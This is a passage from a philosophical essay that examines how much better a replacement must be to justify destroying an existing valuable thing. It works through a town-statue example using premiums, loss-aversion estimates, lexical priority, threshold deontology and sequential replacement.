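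Scheffler's rationale can't help Cohen in any case, because it concerns the agent. Hurka's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of someone who must choose between saving her own life and saving two strangers. She may save herself, but a third party who could save either her or the strangers must save the strangers. Cohen's bias is impersonal, so a visitor with no attachment to the statue has the same reason to spare it as the townspeople have. Scheffler's prerogative also leaves people free to do what is best overall. Cohen thinks a town that happily exchanges its statue for a slightly better one makes a mistake, and a defence of people's freedom to do less than the best doesn't support that claim.

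The size of the multiplier doesn't carry over either. A tenfold weight may seem modest for one's own life, but for the town's statue it would rule out any replacement worth less than 100.

A permission to favour oneself can have different effects in different relationships. Hurka and Esther Shubert defended a flexible version in a 2012 paper subtitled "A Moving Band". In the encyclopedia's illustration, a person may prefer one unit of good for herself to as many as ten for a stranger. She may also prefer one unit for the stranger to as many as two for herself. If her duty to benefit her own child is five times as strong, she may prefer one unit for herself to at most two for the child, but may give up three or four units so that the child can have one. The band of permissible choices has moved in the child's favour, although her permission to favour herself has the same weight.

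Applied to replacement, the idea makes the required improvement depend on the strength of the reason for having the new thing as well as the premium on the old one. Suppose the town's reason to provide a unit of medical care is five times as strong as its reason to acquire a unit of beauty. A new statue must then improve on the old one by more than 3 units, but for a clinic on the same site an improvement of 0.6 units is enough to match the premium. A single figure for "how much better" would be wrong in one case or the other. Only part of the model transfers. The band for a person has two edges because she may favour others as well as herself, but Cohen does not need a permission to replace a statue with a worse one.

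Several philosophers let the weight increase with the stakes, which makes the premium convex in the terms used here. The encyclopedia suggests that a person may be free to avoid a headache unless the benefit to others is at least five times as great, and free to avoid losing her legs or her life unless it is at least twenty or thirty times as great. *A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory* (1997) also gives up the constant ratio, to meet a new objection to Scheffler. A variable weight is appealing partly because a single ratio may not give acceptable results for both trivial and terrible sacrifices, just as no fixed margin suits both the ornament and the cathedral.

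A ratio that increases with the stakes creates another counting problem. With a constant ratio of ten to one, if each of a person's hundred small sacrifices brings others ten times as much good as she gives up, so does the whole series. With an increasing ratio, it matters whether we count the hundred sacrifices separately or as one large one. Many people welcome this in ethics, because they think that someone who has already given a great deal has a stronger claim to stop. A statue makes no sacrifices, so this defence is not available for a convex premium on statues.

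### Whether behaviour could supply the number

In his reply to Kagan, Scheffler remarked that giving up a benefit one already has tends to hurt more than doing without a comparable benefit one has never had. Economists and psychologists call this loss aversion and measure it with a coefficient. A coefficient of 2 means that a loss weighs twice as heavily as a gain of the same size. In the simplest model, someone with that coefficient will accept a coin flip that could lose them £100 only if they could win more than £200.

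The loss-aversion coefficient looks like the number Cohen left out. In *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) collected 607 estimates reported in 150 articles between 1992 and 2017. The mean was 1.955, with a 95 per cent probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. If we treat the mean as a weight on the loss of existing value, it gives a proportional premium of 95.5 per cent, so the town should keep its statue worth 10 unless the new one is worth more than 19.55.

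Other estimates differ considerably. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) compares the result with Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 figure of 2.25 and with two earlier meta-analyses. One, covering 33 studies of consumers' brand choices, estimated 1.49 or 1.73 depending on the model. The other, covering 17 studies of financial lotteries, estimated 1.31. The statue's replacement would have to be worth more than 13.1 on the lowest estimate and more than 22.5 on the highest.

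The lottery studies show why none of the figures measures Cohen's premium. Money has no final value and so carries no premium, yet people are averse to losing it. The coefficient of 1.31 in a lottery must therefore come from something other than regard for existing valuable things, and the same cause may also help explain why people refuse to part with statues.

The endowment effect seems closer to Cohen's subject, because it concerns particular objects. Suppose the owner of a mug won't sell it for less than £6, and a similar person who doesn't own one won't pay more than £3. The ratio is 2, or a premium of 100 per cent. But prices also depend on what people have to spend. Someone who inherits a house might refuse £1 million for it, although she could never have paid more than £200,000 to buy it, and the ratio of 5 depends more on her savings than on the house. An owner may also ask for more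 than a mug is worth to her because she suspects that the buyer knows something she doesn't. Even a ratio that excluded these influences would compare the mug with money, whereas Cohen compares an existing statue with one that could replace it.

Loss aversion can still matter to the town's decision, because the distress of losing something is one of the ordinary drawbacks of replacement. Kagan thought any adequate account of a person's good should allow for the special hardship of abandoning one's projects, whatever we think of prerogatives. But if the town counts that distress as a drawback and then sets the premium at 95.5 per cent because people dislike losses, it counts the same distress twice.

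The coefficient also cannot settle whether the required improvement is a fixed margin or a percentage. It is a multiplier on losses, so a researcher who estimates one has already assumed a constant ratio. To decide, we would need to know how people's refusals change as the value of the thing increases.

Better measurements would still only describe what people do. If a recession made everyone more anxious about losses and the average coefficient rose from 2 to 3, old statues would not deserve more protection. Some of the behaviour may also be a mistake, and there are tests for that. People's responses are still relevant, since philosophers rely on judgements about cases, as Scheffler does when he appeals to common-sense morality. The responses that would count most come from people who have no stake in the outcome and who know that the new statue is better and will cost nothing, but these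 people may well disagree. If half of them would keep the old statue against anything worth less than 11 and the other half against anything worth less than 30, the average threshold is 20.5, which nobody in the group holds.

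## Lexical priority and duties with a threshold

A conservative who doubts they can find the right number could adopt strict lexical priority for existing things, which needs no number. Under this rule, no gain from creating something new justifies the loss of an existing thing that has final value. The town must keep its statue worth 10 whether the sculptor offers one worth 11 or one worth a billion. The new statue's value matters only when two plans are equally good for everything that already exists. No finite Δ(x) in Bader's formula would have this effect.

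Cohen's words "within limits" exclude lexical priority for existing value as a general rule. He had good reason to set limits, because almost any building work destroys something with a little final value, such as a meadow or an old garden wall. The rule would still allow a hospital to replace a cottage, because the patients it would save also exist already and their lives outweigh the cottage. But the value of a new thing itself could never justify the loss of an existing one. The rule would therefore forbid demolishing a garden wall to make way for the finest building ever designed, unless existing people would enjoy the building enough to make up for the loss of the wall.

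### Persons and species

Lexical priority may be more plausible for a few things, most obviously persons and perhaps species, than for everything. Many people who would trade a cottage for a palace would not let one person die to make room for a happier one, although, as Nebel points out, classical utilitarians believe morality can require even killing the first person.

Lexical priority could be by kind, ranking persons above statues so that no number of statues makes up for the loss of a person, or by existence, ranking actual persons above merely possible ones. Suppose Ann has a welfare of 60, and only her death would allow doctors to create Beth, with a welfare of 80. Priority by kind does not protect Ann from being replaced, because Beth is a person too, so a maximiser can accept it and still choose Beth. Similarly, a rule that ranks species above artworks gives no reason to spare a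 species of bird if a finer one could take its place, and a rule that ranks persons above everything else would not protect humanity from being replaced by AI successors who were themselves persons.

Priority by existence protects Ann, and would even if Beth's welfare were 80 million. Nebel's work suggests an argument for it, though he doesn't draw so strong a conclusion. Many philosophers think it cannot be better for a person to exist than never to have existed, often because if she had never existed, there would have been nobody for whom her absence was worse. Ann already exists, and her life as a whole will go better if it continues. If we should promote people's good only for their sakes, we have a reason to keep Ann alive and no reason of the same kind to create Beth.

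Nebel claims only that we have a pro tanto reason to preserve such things. Lexical priority requires the further claim that nothing else could count in favour of creating Beth, not even that a world with her in it would be better. People who find that consideration compelling will reject the priority, and others will hardly need it, since they see nothing in favour of creating Beth that could outweigh Ann's life.

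The priority also protects much smaller interests than Ann's life. If creating a billion flourishing people would benefit no existing person, and the only harm were a headache for Ann, the rule would forbid creating them. The rule also gives no guidance about most future people, because our choices affect which particular people are born. Bader illustrates the problem with objects. Suppose that x will disappear whatever we do, and that we decide whether y or z takes its place. Something will fill x's place whatever we choose, but neither y nor z is certain to exist. Bader concludes that, for future things, the bias concerns whether something fills the place, not which particular thing does.

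### Chains of small steps

Philosophers call claims like "no number of statues makes up for a person" claims of value superiority. *Value Superiority* (Arrhenius and Rabinowicz 2015) defines two forms. One object is strongly superior to another if it is better than any number of objects of the other's type. It is weakly superior if some number of objects of its own type is better than any number of objects of the other's type. W. D. Ross thought that no amount of pleasure equals any amount of virtue, which is a claim of strong superiority. Derek Parfit thought that a century of ecstasy would give him a better life than an eternity in which the only good things were muzak and potatoes. This claim requires only weak superiority, since a single ecstatic second might be worth less than the eternity.

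Lexical priority is one explanation of superiority, in which the better thing has a finite value of a higher order. Others use the term more loosely. Knutsson, for example, treats "value lexicality" and "value superiority" as synonyms.

Both definitions compare types, and Arrhenius and Rabinowicz assume that replacing an object with another of the same type never changes the value of the whole it belongs to. This suits a priority of one kind of thing over another. But an existing statue and an exact duplicate that nobody has made yet would belong to the same type, unless already existing made a statue better, as the value reading of Cohen's bias implies.

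The best-known objection to lexical views uses a chain of ancestors. Suppose that Ann's life is strongly superior to the life of a small fish, so that no number of fish would make up for losing her. Ann's ancestors, traced back far enough, are small fish, and each parent in the line hardly differs from its child. If no child is strongly superior to its parent, then for each child, some number of lives like its parent's is at least as good as the child's own. Suppose that number is always a thousand. Then a thousand lives like Ann's mother's are at least as good as Ann's, a million lives like her grandmother's are at least as good as those, and so on, until some enormous but finite number of fish lives is at least as good as Ann's. This contradicts the first assumption. Anyone who keeps that assumption must therefore accept that somewhere in the line, one child's life outweighs any number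 of lives like its parent's.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove the general result, assuming that we can rank all the things in question, that the ranking is transitive, and that replacing a part of a whole with something at least as good never makes the whole worse. The best reply to the chain argument denies the last assumption, which they call Independence. Their example has three types of object. A single object of each type is worth 5, 3 and 2 respectively, and each further object of the same type adds half as much value as the one before.

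| Type | One object | Two | Three | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 | 10 |
| B | 3 | 4.5 | 5.25 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |

One A is better than any number of Cs, because the Cs never total 4. But three Bs are better than one A, and three Cs are better than one B, so the chain from A to C doesn't have the kind of sharp break that was a problem for the lexical view.

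A milder break remains, because two As are better than any number of Bs, and two Bs are better than any number of Cs. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove, without Independence, that if the first member of a chain is weakly superior to the last, some member is weakly superior to its immediate neighbour. They also derive a similar result for a looser relation without assuming that we can rank everything. *Millian Superiorities* notes that this doesn't hold for strong superiority, since the first member can be strongly superior to the last without any member being strongly superior to its neighbour.

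One could conclude that there are no superiorities, at least where such chains exist. The alternative is to accept that a thing can be weakly superior to something only slightly worse, so superiority need not be a radical difference. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz think the right response may vary between domains. It seems odd that enough pleasures of one intensity would outrank any number of pleasures that are barely less intense, but such superiority may be more acceptable if a good life includes things such as achievement.

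The appeal to diminishing value works better for art than for lives. A museum's fiftieth similar landscape may add less than its first. It is much harder to believe that one more of Ann's distant ancestors would hardly matter because so many others like it already existed, but the reply requires this for creatures all along the line. So the reply is least convincing for persons, where the priority was most attractive.

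For statues, however, the idea of a limit fits Cohen's view quite well. Suppose that one souvenir figurine is worth 2 and that further figurines add 1, a half, and so on, so that their total value stays below 4. Then no number of figurines could make up for melting down a statue worth 5, even without a premium, but a single new statue worth 20 could. A conservative can therefore hold that no number of lesser things makes up for certain losses and still accept a good enough replacement.

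The chain argument still seems to apply to priority by existence, because losses come in degrees, even though the difference between what exists and what doesn't is large. The town could melt the statue down, break off an arm, chip a finger or rub away a fleck of the surface. If preventing every such loss had lexical priority, saving the fleck would outrank building a new cathedral. If only preventing total loss has it, the statue has this protection against some amount of damage but not against very slightly less. The best reply is that only the statue's continued existence has priority, and any lesser damage is weighed in the ordinary way. This puts the break in a natural place, although it may be unclear how much of a statue the town can lose before it has no statue left.

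### Small risks

A lexical view also has to deal with risk. Suppose that saving a life has lexical priority over ordinary benefits, and that someone therefore chooses whichever option is least likely to cost a life, using other benefits only to break ties. She is comparing two plans for a town festival. The first has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident and would bring pleasure worth 1,000. The second has a two-in-a-million chance and would bring pleasure worth a million. She must choose the first, however much pleasure the second would bring. Because two options are hardly ever exactly equally dangerous, the other benefits would almost never affect her decisions.

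If we ignore chances of loss below some level, on the ground that a tiny chance of a loss is not itself a loss, many small risks can add up to a loss that the priority forbids. Suppose a million towns each expose a statue to a one-in-a-million chance of destruction for a gain of 1. If each town may ignore its own risk, then on average the towns will together lose one statue and gain a million. A single authority that deliberately exchanged one statue for a gain of a million would violate the priority, yet it would get the same result on average by approving the towns' decisions one at a time. It could avoid this by adding up the risks before applying the cut-off, but it would then need a principle for deciding which risks to group together, and the total risk from ordinary life over a few decades would certainly be too large to ignore.

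A better reply is to apply the priority to actions instead of outcomes. Perhaps nothing could justify destroying a statue to replace it, but a town may move its statue to a sunnier square even though the crane might drop it. The town isn't trading the statue for anything, just as a driver who takes a small risk of hitting someone isn't sacrificing that person to arrive on time. This fits Cohen's complaint, which was about people who treat valuable things as containers they can discard. The reply leaves some cases unclear, such as a casting method that improves the old statue but has a one-in-ten chance of ruining it. It also works only if the absolute rule is a prohibition. If the town also had a lexically prior duty to keep its statue safe, it would have to spend every pound that could reduce the danger at all before spending anything on new art.

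### A status instead of extra value

The reply to the risk argument treats the bias as a duty, and Bader has a different reason for doing so. He objects that we can't make the bearers of value matter, as Cohen wanted, just by assigning them more value. If a curator counts a painting as worth 13 instead of 10, a painting worth 14 still makes up for its loss completely. Bader finds it more promising to think of existing things as having "a certain status that is to be respected."

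Nebel calls a similar idea "status-value" and compares it to the Kantian claim that people have dignity and not a price. A thing with status-value is worth caring about for its own sake, but its status is not a quantity for us to increase. Nebel doubts that caring about a thing in this way is enough to rule out replacing it. Suppose you treasure a dress that belonged to Princess Diana, and you lose it but gain another of her dresses that is equally valuable in the same way. You could accept the exchange without thinking only about value. Nebel therefore relies on the further claim that being preserved is good for the thing itself.

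If respect does require us to keep existing things, the bias resembles a constraint in deontology, the family of moral theories on which some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. A constraint that never yields brings back the problems of lexical priority, so many deontologists accept threshold deontology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* gives the example that someone may not torture an innocent person to save two lives but may do so to save a thousand. Alexander's *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000) examines the legal philosopher Michael Moore's version, on which consequentialist principles override deontological ones once enough lives are at risk.

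A duty with a threshold might forbid the town to melt the statue worth 10 unless the gain exceeds 40. The town would then have to refuse a new statue worth 50 but could accept one worth 51. A premium of 40 would give the same results, so we need other cases to distinguish the readings.

Suppose a flood threatens two other statues, each also worth 10, and the town can save them only by melting down the first and using the metal to strengthen a barrier. If each statue carries a premium of 40, the town loses 50 and saves 100, so it should melt the statue. If the town instead has a duty not to destroy statues, with a threshold of 40, it should leave the statue alone because the net gain is only 10. Deontologists usually apply this kind of duty to killing one person to prevent two other deaths.

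The readings can also differ once the gain has passed the threshold. Suppose a town could build a hospital on one site by destroying one statue, for a net gain of 60, or a larger hospital on another site by destroying two, for a net gain of 65. A premium of 40 per statue reduces these gains to 20 and −15, which favours the smaller hospital. But if only consequences matter past the threshold, the town should build the larger one and destroy a second statue for an extra gain of 5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports some uncertainty about how to reason past the threshold. Cook (2017), in *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*, recounts an analogy of Moore's in which consequences rise like water behind a dam until they spill over the top. The analogy suits a view on which the dam still holds back the water below its rim. On that view, the second statue should keep its protection,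 and the duty gives the same answer as the premium.

Cohen also appears not to have thought of his bias as a constraint. Drawing on comments by Hurka, he distinguished it from the deontological idea that replacing a thing breaks a prohibition, because conservatism can require us to preserve things. If the town leaves its frost-cracked statue to decay, it doesn't break a prohibition on destroying statues, but Cohen's conservative still has reason to repair the statue.

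A defender of the duty reading can answer that not all duties are prohibitions. Parents have a duty to feed their children, and the town could likewise have a duty to look after its statue. But in the flood case, the town would then have one duty not to melt the first statue and two duties to preserve the others. If these duties are equally strong, the town should probably melt the first, as the premium implied, and the readings agree again. If the duty not to destroy is stronger, the readings still differ, but the conservative needs two thresholds, just as she needed two premiums to treat melting and neglect differently.

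The analogy with threshold deontology is also imperfect because a better statue doesn't avert a disaster. According to Alexander, Moore thinks that good consequences justify a normally forbidden act especially when the act averts horrible consequences, rather than merely making people quite well off. If the duty to keep existing things could be overridden only to avert a disaster, no improvement would ever be enough by itself. The town could demolish its statue for a fever hospital but not for the greatest statue in the world. This would give the duty lexical priority over mere improvements, which fits poorly with Cohen's wording, since his limit concerns replacement "by something more valuable", not emergencies. A conservative who borrows from threshold deontology must therefore decide whether to count benefits fully toward the threshold or to discount them.

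### Whether every threshold is arbitrary

Anthony Ellis, in *Deontology and the Arbitrary* (1992), argues that deontologists who accept thresholds owe an account of where the thresholds lie and cannot give one. He imagines that terrorists threaten to kill hostages unless he murders someone else. Most deontologists think it would be wrong to commit the murder to save one hostage, and Ellis supposes that they would permit it to save 400. They therefore seem committed to four inconsistent claims: that there is a number of hostages at which the murder becomes right, that only an arbitrary choice could specify that number, that the number marks the difference between right and wrong, and that this difference cannot be arbitrary.

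Ellis traces the problem to the lack of a common measure. On a deontological view, the wrongness of murder doesn't come from its consequences, so we have no way to determine how many good consequences would balance it. He contrasts this with speeding on an empty road to get a heart-attack patient to hospital. People may disagree about when such an excuse is adequate, but speed limits exist to reduce the risk of death and injury, and the excuse concerns the same risk.

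The objection also applies to Cohen's bias if we read the bias as a duty. The town's scale already includes the old statue's 10 points of value, and the new statue's value goes on the same scale. That leaves the old statue's status, which by hypothesis is not an amount of value. Bader argued that a bias that can be outweighed must be commensurable with the gain from replacement. Ellis would ask how a status could be commensurable with that gain.

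Deontologists often reply that weighing such things takes judgement. Ellis calls this "little more than bluff and rhetoric", because judgement needs considerations to work on, and they identify none. He also doesn't think there is a precise threshold that we happen not to know. Someone who thinks a foetus becomes a person at a precise moment can at least imagine a further fact that would settle when, but we already know everything relevant about the difference between saving 26 hostages and saving 27.

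The most popular reply is that the threshold is vague. A man who gains one hair at a time eventually stops being bald, although no single hair makes the difference. Similarly, replacing the town's statue could be wrong at 11, right at 1,000 and neither clearly right nor clearly wrong over some range between. Ellis accepts that this removes the sharp cut-off, but he argues that placing a vague range between 50 and 60 hostages is just as arbitrary as placing a precise point at 57. People's agreement about colours settles where the range between red and orange lies, so that range isn't arbitrary. But agreement can't settle a moral question in this way, because a person must be able to judge that her whole community is mistaken.

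Cook argues, by contrast, that we can locate thresholds without arbitrariness by appealing democratically to people's commonsense moral intuitions. For Cohen's bias, this appeal has the same problem as averaging people's responses to a replacement, since people may disagree. Ellis is right that even where everyone agrees, we'd want to know why. But his standard may be too high. If we are sure that it is wrong to melt the statue for a gain of 1 and right to do so for a gain of a billion, we already treat the gain as relevant to whether the duty still holds, even if we can't explain the rate. A maximiser who weighs the beauty of a statue against the relief of headaches also needs a rate of exchange, and can rarely justify one rate over another very close to it. Ellis himself doubts that the notions of measurement that consequentialism relies on are clearly coherent. So the charge of arbitrariness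 applies as much to a 30 per cent premium as to a threshold, and gives little reason to prefer the value reading.

Another reply is that thresholds vary with the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a fixed threshold, which is the same for every duty, from a sliding scale, on which the threshold rises with the wrong in question, so that it takes much less to justify stepping on a snail than stepping on a baby. Cook thinks that we must examine how stringent a duty is before asking what would override it. In the town's case, a sliding scale explains why it takes more to justify melting a statue than chipping one, and why a cathedral has more protection than a garden ornament. It also answers the complaint that deontologists picked a number at random and applied it everywhere. But the scale still needs a rate, and someone who sets the threshold at four times the value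 of what the town destroys must still explain why it isn't five. The encyclopedia adds that a sliding scale may give the same verdicts as a consequentialism that puts extra weight on what the agent does. In Cohen's case, this would be close to a proportional premium that applied to destroying things but not to losing them.

*The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018) defends Moore's view against Alexander's version of the charge, that thresholds are ad hoc additions with no basis in the theory they rescue. It holds that the more stringent of two conflicting obligations prevails. The threshold is then the point at which the obligation to save the hostages becomes stronger than the obligation not to kill, so nobody has to add it. This works well when the town is deciding whether to demolish its statue for a hospital, since it has obligations to the sick. It is less helpful when the alternative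 is a better statue. If the town has no obligation to create beautiful things, no competing obligation can become more stringent than its duty to the old statue, and the limit that Cohen wanted disappears. Cohen's conservative would have to say that the value of possible things also generates obligations, or at least reasons strong enough to release us from one.

Alexander also raised a problem about cases just below a threshold. If we are one life short of the number that would justify killing an innocent person, it seems we could pull one more person into danger and then kill the innocent person to save everybody. Similarly, suppose the town's threshold is 40 and a developer's building would bring a gain of 39. He lets a neighbouring flowerbed worth 2 run wild, adds its restoration to his plans, and presents a gain of 41. The town can block this by measuring gains from how things stood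 before he neglected the flowerbed. But if the flowerbed had run wild by accident, the statue would still lose its protection because of a few weeds. Any rule that moves from "keep" to "replace" at a definite point, including a premium, has this oddity, and a vague threshold only spreads it over a wider range.

Cook thinks that a theory counts as deontological only if its thresholds are high. The philosopher Thomas Nagel suggested fifty innocent lives as an example of an evil large enough to justify killing an innocent person, and Cook takes this to imply a ratio of about 50 to 1. At that ratio, the town would have to refuse any replacement for its statue worth less than 500. Someone who would accept a statue worth 20 doesn't have a constraint in Cook's sense. Cook would describe her position as a form of pluralism, in which several kinds of reason compete and none is dominant. That may suit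 Cohen better, since he spoke of ingredients in a cake.

Ellis proposes modelling morality on the law. A legislature that needs a cut-off can choose an arbitrary point within a non-arbitrary range set by the aim of the legislation. Similarly, a town council could pass a bylaw that lets developers replace a listed statue only with something at least 50 per cent better. Nobody would have to believe that 50 per cent was the morally correct figure. But the council would need to know what the bylaw was for, because protecting people's attachments could support a different range from respecting the statue itself.

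## Replacement in several steps

A town that keeps its statue long enough will get more than one offer to replace it, and each choice affects the next. Bader describes a case with three things, adapted here to the town's statue. The existing statue, x, is worth 10, and the sculptor could replace it with y, worth 12, or z, worth 14. With a fixed margin of 3, a replacement must be worth more than 13, so the town may replace x with z but not with y. Suppose the council mistakenly chooses y. The margin now applies to y, so its replacement must be worth more than 15, and the town is no longer allowed to replace it with z.

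While x was standing, the council should have preferred z to y. Once y is in place, the rule forbids replacing it with z, the statue the town should have had. Bader adds that the council doesn't seem to have made any mistake that it now needs to correct.

### Small steps and large leaps

Suppose a town's statue is worth 10 points, and the town will replace the statue only with one that is better by a margin of 3. If a sculptor can improve the statue by 2 points each time he recasts it, the town must refuse him every time, and its statue will be worth 10 forever. A rival who can add 4 points each time may recast it as often as she likes, raising its value to 14, then 18, then 22. The rule therefore favours sudden replacement over gradual improvement, though people of a conservative temperament usually prefer gradual change.

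If every statue is on offer from the start, this never leaves the town with a statue more than 3 points worse than the best available. If each improvement becomes possible only after the previous one, the loss has no limit. Ten recastings by the patient sculptor would have given the town a statue worth 30.

He could offer two recastings in a single contract. The gain from 10 to 14 is large enough to outweigh the bias, and the intermediate statue has no premium when the council votes because it doesn't exist yet. But after the first recasting it does exist, which gives the council reason to cancel the second. The council can then complete the plan only by ignoring the bias.

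A college that changes part by part, reforming one custom a year, is still the same college, so the premium on the college as a whole doesn't apply. If the customs also have final value, a 30 per cent premium requires each new custom to be more than 30 per cent better than the old one, the same standard as for replacing them all at once.

Otherwise, a proportional premium has the same problem. At 30 per cent, the replacement for x must again be worth more than 13, which allows z and excludes y, and the replacement for y must be worth more than 15.6, which excludes z. The town must refuse every improvement of 20 per cent, although it would accept two of them made at once, a 44 per cent improvement.

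Changing the shape of the premium would not help either. Suppose y's value exactly equals the existing thing's value plus its premium. The town may not replace the existing thing with y, because the gain only matches the premium, but it may replace it with z, which is very slightly better than y. If the town already has y, it may not replace y with z unless y's own premium is smaller than that slight difference. A maximiser, who applies no premium, avoids this result, as does someone who never accepts a replacement. Any bias between these extremes produces it, as long as a new thing gains its premium as soon as it exists.

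### Regret before and welcome afterwards

The new statue's premium also changes how the town should feel about the replacement. Before the council replaces x with y, the town stands to lose 13 and gain 12, so it should regret the prospect. Once y is in place, its own premium counts too, and the town has lost 13 and gained 15. Bader concludes that people should lament the replacement in advance and be glad of it, or at least neutral, afterward. If y were worth only 10, its premium would bring the gain to 13, equal to the loss, and the town should be indifferent to a replacement it had reason to prevent the day before.

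Expecting to be glad of something is not always a reason to do it. Nebel mentions Cohen's example of the pyramids and the slavery behind them. Someone can be glad that the pyramids exist without thinking it was right to use slaves to build them, and the wrong done to the slaves remains a reason for regret. But in the town's case, the only objection to the swap was a net loss of value, and the new statue's premium has turned that loss into a gain.

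Cohen could again reply that y's premium shouldn't count, because it depends on the town's own choice. If this means that y can never acquire a premium because the town chose to make it, the town may melt it the following week for a statue worth 12.1. Almost every artefact would then lose its protection, since somebody chose to make it, and so would All Souls, since somebody chose to found it. If the reply means that only the people who made the choice must ignore the premium, this year's council may melt y for a tiny gain but next year's council may not, although the statue and the gain are the same.

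The workable version applies the exclusion to one decision at a time. The new statue has no premium in the vote on whether to cast it, but has one in every later vote. This is close to Bader's reading of Cohen, in which the bias covers whatever exists independently of the options under consideration. This version gives the council a definite answer at each vote. But it doesn't solve either problem, because y still becomes harder to replace as soon as it exists, and people looking back are no longer deciding whether to make it.

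The duty reading accounts for hindsight better. If the 3 points measure what the town owed to x, the town failed in its duty, and what it now owes to y doesn't make up for that. The town can regret melting x and still think it should keep y. But the duty to y is enough to exclude z, so the problem with small steps remains.

Bader thinks Cohen leaves open a further question about timing. Suppose y will replace x whatever we do, but we can choose when. Cherishing x seems to favour delay. But y is also certain to exist, and delaying the replacement might fail to respect y.

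### How long a limited bias protects things

A limited bias of any size allows replacements that are good enough, and those can be replaced in turn. Suppose the best statue anyone could make is worth 10 this year, and this value rises by 2 per cent a year. Statues keep their value, recasting is free, and the town replaces its statue as soon as its rule allows. A maximiser would replace the statue every year. The table gives the year of each replacement under other rules.

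| Premium | First replacement | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed margin of 3 | Year 14 | Year 25 | Year 34 |
| 30 per cent | Year 14 | Year 28 | Year 42 |
| Convex (square, divided by 10) | Year 36 | Year 93 | Year 194 |
| 900 per cent (more than ten times as good) | Year 117 | Year 234 | Year 351 |

The fixed margin protects each statue for less time than the last, because 3 points are a smaller share of a higher value. Once the town's statue is worth more than 150, a single year's progress exceeds the margin and the town replaces the statue every year. Under the 30 per cent premium, every statue lasts 14 years. Under the convex rule, the intervals lengthen but the replacements never stop. Even requiring a tenfold improvement keeps the original in place for little more than a century.

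Cohen objected to keeping things only until something slightly better comes along. A limited bias keeps them until something considerably better comes along, which will eventually happen if progress is steady. The protection is permanent only if there is a limit on how valuable a replacement can be. If no statue could be worth more than 20, a fixed margin of 3 would permanently protect any statue worth 17 or more.

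These calculations count the premium once, at the moment of replacement. *Against Conservatism About Value*, a post on the blog Bentham's Bulldog, distinguishes "one-shot" from "long-term" conservatism. On the one-shot view, losing and replacing a valuable thing is bad at that moment. On the long-term view, it is bad for as long as the original would have lasted, so replacing a painting with a hundred years left is bad for all of those years.

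The post objects to the one-shot view because it sometimes favours replacing your child. If a replacement loses 1,000 units of value and the new child would be happier by 1,500, the view implies that you should accept. A commenter defends the view by comparing conservatives to deontologists who accept thresholds, and argues that conservatives should be moderates, who insist only that marginal improvements aren't enough.

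The reply is reasonable for statues, but most parents would refuse the exchange however large the gain, and a moderate needs to explain why. Another problem is that small gains add up. Suppose the old statue provides 10 units of value a year and the new one 10.1. After thirty years, the gain would offset a one-time replacement penalty of 3 units, and the town would be ahead from then on. For things that last for centuries, a modest one-time penalty therefore permits the marginal improvements that the moderate wanted to rule out.

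A continuing penalty avoids this, but the post gives a counterexample. In one world, a barely happy person lives forever. In another, a slightly happier person replaces him after a hundred years, a still happier person replaces her after another hundred, and so on. The long-term conservative thinks each replacement makes things worse. After an immense number of years, everyone alive in the second world is extremely well off, but if "worse than" is transitive, the conservative must conclude that this world is worse than the first.

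How damaging this is depends on whether the charges accumulate. Suppose the immortal's welfare is 10 a year, each successor's is 1 higher than the last, and each replacement carries a permanent charge of 3 a year. After the first replacement a year is worth 11 − 3 = 8, after the second 12 − 6 = 6, and after the tenth 20 − 30 = −10. If the conservative instead makes a single permanent charge of 3 a year for the loss of the original person, a year is worth 8, 9, 10 and 11 after the first four replacements, and from the fourth on each year is better than it would have been with the immortal. But then only the first replacement counts as a loss, and the later people have no protection against being replaced.

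Another commenter under the post rejects the comparison, arguing that an immortal's whole life contains far more good than any of the shorter lives, even if those are a thousand times better from moment to moment, so a world of immortals seems closer to utopia. This is persuasive if we compare lives one by one, but not if we add up the welfare of all the successors. The same commenter suggests that the charge could be a fixed penalty, a proportion of the value that the replaced person would have gone on to produce, or a mixture of the two. A proportional charge deals with the problem of small gains. If the old statue would have provided 10 units a year for another century, a 30 per cent charge comes to 300 units, while a replacement that provides an extra 0.1 a year gains only 10 over the same period.

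### Existing evils

If existing evils carry a penalty, a town can keep replacing them with worse ones, whereas the matching premium on good things can leave it stuck with what it has. Suppose the town needs a transmission mast, every possible design spoils the view, and an existing mast carries a penalty of 3. As with the eyesore in the earlier example, a mast worth −10 then counts as −13 and gives way to one worth −12. Once built, the new mast counts as −15, so one worth −14 replaces it. After ten such replacements the town has a mast worth −30. Bader points out that a sequence like this can lead from a mildly bad situation to an utterly miserable one.

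The change of attitude is also reversed, since the town wants each new mast beforehand and regrets it afterwards, having exchanged −13 for −15. It could even switch back and forth between two designs. A mast worth −12 counts as −15 once it exists, so returning to the old design at −10 counts as an improvement, and so does switching again to −12. A contractor could charge for every exchange. This cannot happen with good things, because each swap that the premium allows leads to something more valuable, so the town never returns to an earlier design.

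The simplest solution is to have no bias about bad things. Nebel takes this view of injustice and harm, saying that conservatism gives us no reason to preserve them. A conservative who agrees still has to explain to Bader why we should "love the lovable" but not despise the despicable. A possible answer is that someone who despises an ugly mast wants less ugliness, and a worse mast doesn't provide it. This answer is incomplete, since Cohen's bias concerns particular things, and a prisoner may be glad to be rid of a particular guard even if the next is slightly crueller. But few people would think the prisoner had reason to arrange the change, which supports treating good and bad differently even without a full explanation.

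Quigley thinks people can be conservative about bad things in the ordinary way, by favoring what already exists. Someone attached to an unjust law has an indefensible bias of this kind, but breaking the attachment still does her some harm. Such a bias would stop the slide, because the town would count the existing mast, worth −10, as −7 and refuse anything worse. It would also refuse a mast worth −8, even though that would be an improvement.

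### Preferences that depend on what exists

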